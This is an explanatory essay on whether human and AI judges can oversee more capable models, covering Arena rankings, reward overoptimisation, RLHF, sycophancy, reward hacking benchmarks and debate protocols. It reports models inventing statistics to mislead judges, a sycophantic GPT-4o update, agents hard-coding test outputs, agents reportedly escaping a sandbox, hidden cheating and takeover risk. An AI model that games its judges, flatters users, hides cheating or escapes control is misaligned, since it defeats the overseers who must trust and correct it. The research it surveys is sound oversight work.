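Judges with relevant experience can be much more accurate than ordinary judges. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read articles and say whether a person or an AI system had written them. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, correctly identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human articles for AI. They were nearly guessing, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used such models for writing and editing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI.

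Across 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong once. A majority vote would need roughly 1,700 inexperienced readers to be right even 98% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. That is unlikely, because their explanations shared mistaken ideas. They tended to take any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they thought people write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true.

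Voting also helped the experienced readers. One of them caught at least 86% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when that model was told to sound more human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four had noticed different things, so the majority still caught 29 of the 30 o1-pro articles and all 30 of the humanised ones. A panel should have members who are good individually and fail on different cases.

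The experienced readers had no special training, and nobody claims they were more intelligent than the others, but they knew what AI writing looks like. Jones and Bergen, however, found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy, perhaps because using a chatbot teaches people less than editing its prose for a living, or because a short chat provides less evidence than an article. None of these studies compares experts with a crowd at judging whether a difficult medical or legal answer is correct, which matters more for training.

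### Ranking models by public vote

Chatbot Arena collects more votes than any panel of specialists could, and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn them into a ranking. With enough votes, random error should have little effect on the ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data covering two million comparisons and argued that random error still mattered because some companies could choose which scores to publish. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

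Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be too high, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. If 27 variants are identical and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 20 points above their true strength. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

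The size of the effect is disputed. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena, the organisation behind the ranking, replied that these figures result from how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also said the scores of the two identical copies lay within each other's margins of error, and that any company may test variants. The programmer Simon Willison complained that an earlier reply left out the main problem, which is that companies can quietly withdraw scores they don't like.

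Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but the voters' shared preferences remain. If the variants really differ, testing 27 of them finds the one voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies identify their best models, and it is a benefit to the extent that voters like better answers. If they also like longer or more flattering answers, testing selects for those too, and more votes make the selection more exact. Companies can go further and train on the votes.

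Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. These measures deal with luck and unequal access, and neither is meant to change what voters prefer.

### Correcting for style and mixing judges

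A ranking can correct for a preference that someone has identified. The correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for the log-odds that a voter prefers A to B:

log-odds = *r*(A) − *r*(B) + β × (length of A − length of B).

Votes on many pairs of answers that differ in length show how large β is. Suppose two models are equally good, but voters choose the one with longer answers 60% of the time. An uncorrected ranking would put that model 70 points ahead on Arena's scale, and a corrected one would put them level. The correction works only for features that somebody has thought of and can measure, such as length or the number of headings. It may also correct too much. If longer answers are often better because they are more complete, the formula also removes some real differences in quality, and votes alone can't show how much.

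Another remedy is to combine judges who are likely to make different mistakes, though models from different companies may not be different enough. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they shared about two-thirds of their errors. Disagreement between the models was still useful for finding hard cases. When two model judges disagreed about an answer, people disagreed about whether it was correct 8.4 times as often as when the models agreed, so human effort could go to those answers.

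People can also supply what a model judge lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) divided requests into those where a model could improve a poor answer by itself and those where it needed a user's comments. A model judge was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on the requests that needed comments, which is a good reason to keep users on the panel even if the model is the better judge on average.

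Judges can also revise each other's work instead of voting. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters who mark errors in translations reviewed an earlier set of marks, either their own or someone else's. The researchers planted false marks to test whether raters would accept them. Most raters removed most of the false marks, but a minority often left them in. Two separate groups of raters agreed more closely after revising, which the researchers took as a sign of better ratings. It probably is one here, but agreement would also rise if revision spread the same mistake through both groups.

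### Verdicts on questions with later answers

We can't predict how well a crowd of judges could do from their individual accuracy alone, because that also depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. In most studies of raters, researchers measure how often the raters agree without knowing which of them are right.

A better test would use tasks whose answers become known later, such as forecasts, medical diagnoses, and mathematical arguments that someone will eventually formalise. Ordinary raters and specialists would judge the same AI answers separately, before anyone knew the truth. Once the correct answers were known, researchers could calculate how accurate each group was on each kind of question, how strongly its members' errors were correlated, and whether adding judges kept making the majority verdict more accurate. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would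 show whether the judges become less accurate as the models improve.

Where experts already know the answers, they can check a group's judgments without waiting. Bowman and Schiefer discuss a design called sandwiching, in which people without medical training teach a model to make diagnoses until they are satisfied with it, and doctors then examine the result. If the doctors find serious errors that the whole group had approved, adding more untrained people would not have helped. Bowman would want such tests to succeed in many fields and with many models, but would still worry that the methods might fail with a model more capable than any doctor.

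## What happens when training selects for a judge's approval

Tests like these measure how well people judge existing answers, but training changes the answers. It makes whatever the judge approves more common, including answers he approves by mistake. A judge who is accurate enough on ordinary answers to grade a model may therefore not be accurate enough to train one, because he may err much more often once the model has trained on his verdicts.

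### The best of a hundred answers

Selection can achieve a lot even with a poor judge. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to one question and the judge keeps the one he scores highest. The quality of the answers follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The judge's score is

score = quality + error,

where the error also follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and doesn't depend on the quality. Given two random answers, this judge would prefer the better one 75% of the time.

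A perfect judge would pick the best answer, which lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The noisy judge picks the highest score. Scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the highest of 100 averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score:

expected quality = 3.55 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.77.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the general rule that quality's share of the score is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. The table applies the rule to different numbers of answers.

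| Number of answers | Quality of a perfect judge's pick | Quality of the noisy judge's pick | Score the noisy judge gives his pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 5.45 |

An answer 1.77 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 96% of the candidates. If the judge's own answers would be one standard deviation above the mean, he has selected something well above his own level, which would be impossible if the parity claim were true. Five such judges with independent errors could average their scores and select an answer 2.29 standard deviations above the mean. The judge's top score is partly luck, like the best score of many variants on Chatbot Arena, but he still gets better answers when he has more candidates to choose from.

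### When errors have heavy tails

This calculation assumes that very large errors are as rare as very good answers. Suppose an answer scores 10. With normal errors, the most likely explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because two deviations of 5 are far more probable than a single deviation of 10. Suppose instead that one answer in a thousand contains something that makes the judge overrate it by 10 points or more. Only one answer in 3.5 million has a quality of 5 or more, so a score of 10 is almost certainly due to an error and is very weak evidence of quality.

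*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this as a theorem. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error in the judge's score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the judge raises the score an answer must reach, the average quality of the answers that pass eventually falls back to the average of all answers. If the error's tail is light enough, average quality keeps rising. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

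Developers often try to contain such errors by penalising a model for moving far from where it started, as in the training of InstructGPT. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)],

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the trained model produces output *x* and *p*₀(*x*) is the same probability for the original model. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a divergence of about 3.6. But suppose one output in a million earns an undeserved 1,000 points. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, with a divergence of only 0.08. If one output in a hundred million earns 10,000 undeserved points, the model can gain the same 10 points by producing it 0.1% of the time, and the divergence drops to 0.01. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors there is no limit to this. Some models earn arbitrarily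 high scores with almost no divergence and no improvement in quality.

They then tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using tens of thousands of random or generated texts and an automated search for high-scoring ones. Most results suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. This is reassuring about these two models, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. They also think that errors in real reward models probably depend on quality, so the favourable theorem may not apply. Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophic case.

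### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured what happens in practice. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion weights, the gold model, and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, either by picking the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

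At first both scores rose. Later the smaller model's score went on rising while the gold score fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score followed these curves:

best of *n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α describes the early gains and β the later losses. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero, meaning no net gain from optimisation, at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000.

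Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because they only make quality rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A language model with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable candidate didn't exploit the judge sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

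These curves show how a reward model diverges from the gold model whose labels it was trained on. They don't show the gold model's own mistakes, because whatever it preferred counted as correct. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

People who trained such systems had the same trouble. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a remark that Willison (2024) reposted, called a reward model "just a vibe check" and said that training on one can't run for long because the language model learns to game it.

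Later work has found the same pattern in methods that adjust a language model directly to people's choices, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

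Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. From *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in average quality can be no more than roughly

σ√(2 min{*K*, log *M*}),

leaving out a factor for how much comparisons on one question help with others. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks doing harm. This is close to the best-of-100 calculation, since the best of *n* normal draws lies about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean when *n* is large.

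Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a reward model with 70 billion weights. It fitted the peak quality very well, but so did a plain logarithm, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. If the formula is right, there is no fixed limit to the improvement feedback can produce, but further gains require far more comparisons. Doubling the greatest possible gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The formula has yet to be tested with human verdicts.

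### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did use human judges. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing, so they chose two tasks with known answers.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One version of the training used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another used one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the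 model when its program passed the two simplest tests. The test results matched human verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts matched each other.

The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, could run the programs, and didn't know whether an answer was produced before or after the training. They earned more for correct verdicts.

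| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training made the answers hardly any more correct. After the models were trained on verdicts about arguments, the judges were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The models had learned to invent statistics, pick quotations that seemed to support their case, and argue more consistently for wrong answers. The models' programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests,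 so they hadn't become lazy.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, the models were correct more often and misled the judges far less often. This suggests that the cause was the reward rather than a flaw in the training procedure.

Few people can read 5,000 tokens, well over 3,000 words, in three minutes, so the judges had to rely heavily on the arguments. Judges with an hour might have done much better. The study also didn't compare judges of different ability, and it asked only for a verdict of right or wrong. Both language models were small, with about 7 billion weights, but this makes the result more informative about the parity claim, because the judges were surely more intelligent than the models that misled them. A judge who is more intelligent than the candidate therefore may not remain accurate when training selects for his approval.

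### An update that users liked

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

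OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames user ratings for a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report separate tests of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

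The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. The model also did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A user who enjoys being agreed with will probably give a thumbs-up both in training and in a trial, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem.

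The experts noticed something that did not show up in the combined ratings. OpenAI recognised the fault within two days of the release, which suggests that people can correct this kind of error when it is easy to see in ordinary use. The invented statistics in Wen's experiment would be much harder to spot.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Automatic checkers aren't swayed by flattery as human judges are, but a program can still pass their tests without doing its job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to a whole operating system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required.

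Nearly all the agents got close to full marks on the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the expected results for the test inputs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those with over 25,000, but length explained only a modest part of the variation.

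Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This probably overcounts reward hacking, because an agent that tries to make features work together and fails produces the same gap as one that ignores the problem. Both are equally misleading to someone relying on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but we would expect larger ones if the only problem were that capable candidates exploit weak judges.

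Other researchers are trying to separate cheating from honest failure. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini released ImpossibleBench in 2025 to measure how prone language models are to exploiting test cases. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives agents a scoring program that they can read and sometimes edit, then recalculates the score on data they have never seen. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants weaknesses in 89 programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent exploits one. It also notes reports of leading models exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in their evaluation environments, and planted weaknesses might not reveal such exploits.

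### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, in the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By "takeover" he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. Christiano had helped develop training on human feedback, but the month before he told reporters that the method "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

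As Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* summarises the lecture, training moves systems towards whatever earns a higher reward, which may lead them to look for loopholes instead of following people's intentions. Agents penalised for cheating may learn to hide it better. Eventually a system might treat the rules and the people who enforce them as obstacles. Christiano's example was from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that, in his account, the agents were cheating to get a good mark.

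A penalty for cheating can backfire. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are cheats, and the judge catches nine out of ten. If training removes every kind of cheat he catches, only 1% of attempts will still be cheats, but he will catch none of them, and the model will look completely honest to him. If the undetected cheats earn high scores, further training will make them more common.

In the lecture reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said that he had no quantitative model and that any figure would be subjective. He put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, but hoped it was really much lower. Infobae notes that in September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

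The experiments support the first step of his argument, that training on a judge's approval can reward work that only seems good. They give much less support to the later steps, in which a system adopts high scores as a goal, plans against the people who control it, and succeeds.

### Whether the problem stays in check

Developers can update the judge during training by collecting fresh verdicts on the model's latest outputs and retraining the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did in their early experiments. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to final quality. But if the raters all like flattery, fresh verdicts from them won't correct that bias.

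Developers can also optimise less. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, and the formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests how far training can safely go with a given amount of feedback. Optimising less gives up whatever further training might have gained. To find the best stopping point, developers also need a measure of quality that the training doesn't use, but they often rely on human feedback because they have no such measure.

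Better checkers are the most promising remedy in tasks like programming, where people can write hidden tests or check results on new data. Wen's models improved when trained on correct answers, so the remedy works where such answers exist. Elsewhere, developers may need to help the judge, for example with criticism from another model. Hidden tests stay useful only while nobody selects for them. Developers who keep trying new training methods and choose the one that scores best on the hidden tests are also optimising for those tests, though more slowly.

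Experiments can show whether these measures are enough. Researchers would extend a training run to ten or a hundred times its usual length, saving copies of the model during the run. They would compare the judge's scores for these copies with an independent measure of quality, such as hidden tests, the verdicts of experts given plenty of time, or later events. If quality keeps rising with the score, the judge is still good enough to train against. If quality levels off, the judge is now limiting improvement, and if quality falls, further training is making the model worse.

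The gap between score and quality can grow while quality improves, so a growing gap wouldn't settle the matter. For the noisy judge in the first example, the gap grows from 1.77 with 100 answers to 2.72 with 10,000, while the quality of his pick improves by nearly a standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues found that giving agents more attempts did not close the gap on their tasks and sometimes widened it, but this could happen while the programs were improving, if visible scores rose faster than hidden ones. Wen and colleagues measured true quality only before and after training, and Gao and colleagues measured it throughout but used a model to define it. A decisive experiment would need real human verdicts, an independent standard of quality, and measurements throughout training, and researchers would have to repeat it for each new generation of models.

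## Whether a weaker judge can be helped to judge a stronger system

In Leike's programming example, a reviewer who can't find a bug can still confirm it once someone points it out. If AI systems can supply that kind of help, people might go on judging systems more capable than they are, and the parity claim would matter little in practice. Researchers have proposed helping judges with critics, debates and chains of assistants. They have also tried training a strong model on a weak judge's verdicts without helping the judge.

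### Critics and levels of help

The simplest method adds one model, a critic that lists possible flaws in an answer for a person to check. Leike described a test on summaries written by a model, summaries written by people, and summaries in which people had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Evaluators found more flaws in all three groups when they could read a model's criticisms, though he called the effect subtle.

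Critics also report flaws that aren't there, so people still have to check their criticisms. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite earlier research which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Whether a judge with a critic can keep up therefore depends on whether critics improve faster than answers become harder to criticise.

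Leike would repeat the process in levels. At the first level, people train assistants on tasks they can judge reliably alone, such as confirming a reported bug. At the second level, they train systems on tasks they can judge only with the help of those assistants, such as writing a large program. Those systems then help people judge tasks at the third level. For example, proving that a program has a bug may require a complicated test case, and another assistant can look for mistakes in that test case.

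In a related method called amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, the AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Training the system on the combined answer makes it better at answering the original question, so the person can move on to harder ones.

Both methods depend on knowing when to trust an assistant. Leike worries that a system might detect when a task is too hard for its overseers to check and then act as if unsupervised. Mistakes can also accumulate. If each level has an 80% chance of working and the levels fail independently, four levels will all work only 41% of the time.

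### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's false statements. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

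"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate between AI systems to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program's move is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two copies play to the end, the novice can count the score and see who won. The novice sees only one of the possible games, but both copies were playing to win.

Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the person with a program that runs in polynomial time. Call the program *H*, and let *H* = 1 mean that it sides with the first debater, Alice. If Alice makes a statement *x* about a question *q* and Bob replies with *y*, then Alice can be sure of winning when

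there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every".

| Statements before the verdict | Questions the judge can decide, if both sides play perfectly |
|---|---|
| None | P |
| One, by Alice | NP, where Alice's statement is the certificate |
| A fixed number, alternating | A class that may grow with each added statement |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | PSPACE |

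PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger. The proof relies on the known result that every problem in PSPACE can be turned into a game of this form, with a polynomial number of moves and an ending that is quick to check. The side with the true answer can always win. Unlike a certificate, a debate works equally well for "yes" and "no" answers.

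### A dispute that narrows to one number

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes from 0 to 63, when there are 18. She has to give counts for the two halves of the range that add up to 19. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
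|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 |
| 56 to 59 | 2 | 1 |
| 56 to 57 | 1 | 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to claim that 57 is prime. The judge sees that 57 = 3 × 19, so Bob wins. The judge has checked six additions and one number, without counting the primes. A hundred splits would be enough for all numbers below 2^100, which nobody could go through one by one. If Alice's first count had been right, she could have answered truthfully throughout, and Bob would have had no error to find.

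Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the judge has to read very little. Suppose a calculation consists of 2^30 simple logical operations, about a billion. Alice writes down the result of each operation, and Bob names one result that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads 30 bits to identify the operation and three more for its result and inputs.

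These theorems show that a judge can decide questions far beyond its own ability to solve. But they assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues doubted that people would always be good enough judges. A debate about a proof thousands of pages long might depend on one inference full of terms the judge has never seen. People also tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates add up to 40% per round and the rounds are independent, a false claim survives five rounds about 1% of the time. Repeating the check gives no such protection if the person makes the same mistake in every round.

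In 2018 language models could not yet argue well, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The right digit won 88.9% of the time when the program arguing for a wrong digit had to name it beforehand. Comparing this with 59.4% overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge in these debates had only two digits to choose from. When any wrong answer counted as a win for that program, the right digit won 74.4% of the time.

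### Errors that neither debater can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano then ran debates between people, many of them about physics problems. Their *Debate update* reports that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with an error nobody could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a claim that would be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that this claim supports his answer, then defends it with further claims of the same kind. After many steps, he has probably relied on several false claims but doesn't know which ones, so questioning him doesn't help.

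They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater chooses a number *X* and claims that no prime factor is below *X* and none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. In this case the honest debater could probably convince the judge that the test is trustworthy, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

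An honest argument can be as long as a dishonest one. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it, so a dishonest argument will nearly always look the same as an honest one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hopes raised by the PSPACE result were too high. When the debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can trust little beyond what the debaters themselves could have checked.

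Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
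4. She splits that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns points by finding errors in Bob's probabilities and saying whether each is too high or too low. Suppose she makes ten claims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which one. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Together, his estimates imply that the argument fails. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding an error where neither of them can find it.

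The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that survives small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and a reviewer concludes that most studies favour it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most 4% of the time. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000, so a 1% chance of error in each step leaves no guarantee that its conclusion holds.

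The rules reject correct arguments that are unstable, because the rules don't distinguish these from obfuscated ones. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it makes debate less useful for reasoning whose conclusion depends on every step. A proof checker can handle such reasoning in mathematics, but not in a plan or a legal opinion. Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of claims in each step. A July 2026 revision corrects an error about stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

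### Models judging models

The first experiments with language models used debates about a text that the two debaters could read and quote but the judge couldn't read. Researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive, for example by picking the most persuasive of several drafts, helped further. With a single adviser, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. But debate's advantage shrank in experiments where judges could read the text, as Elasky and colleagues point out, so part of the benefit came from giving judges evidence from the text.

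Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not reliably beat having the judge answer the question alone. When the model under judgment could choose its own side, adding an opponent made judges more accurate if that model was wrong and less accurate if it was right.

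Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over a flaw hidden in computer code, and a war game. For the same gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. In the debates, the judge's ability mattered more than the debaters'. But the questions did not get harder as the debaters improved, so a more capable judge may simply have known more of the answers.

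Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge reach better verdicts for use as training rewards. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic accepted or disputed it, giving reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored these verdicts against tests or hidden solutions using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They compared debate with a setup in which the proposer argued for its own answer without a critic.

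| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks they can solve, and the judge can solve | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | None detected |
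| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | None detected |

Debate helped Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the parity claim. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers, the mistake that does the most harm in training. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

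Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On these tasks, then, debate looks much like plain criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and nobody trained a model on the resulting verdicts.

Other researchers have used debates in training, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. It also cites a study by Kenton and colleagues, who found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary AI feedback.

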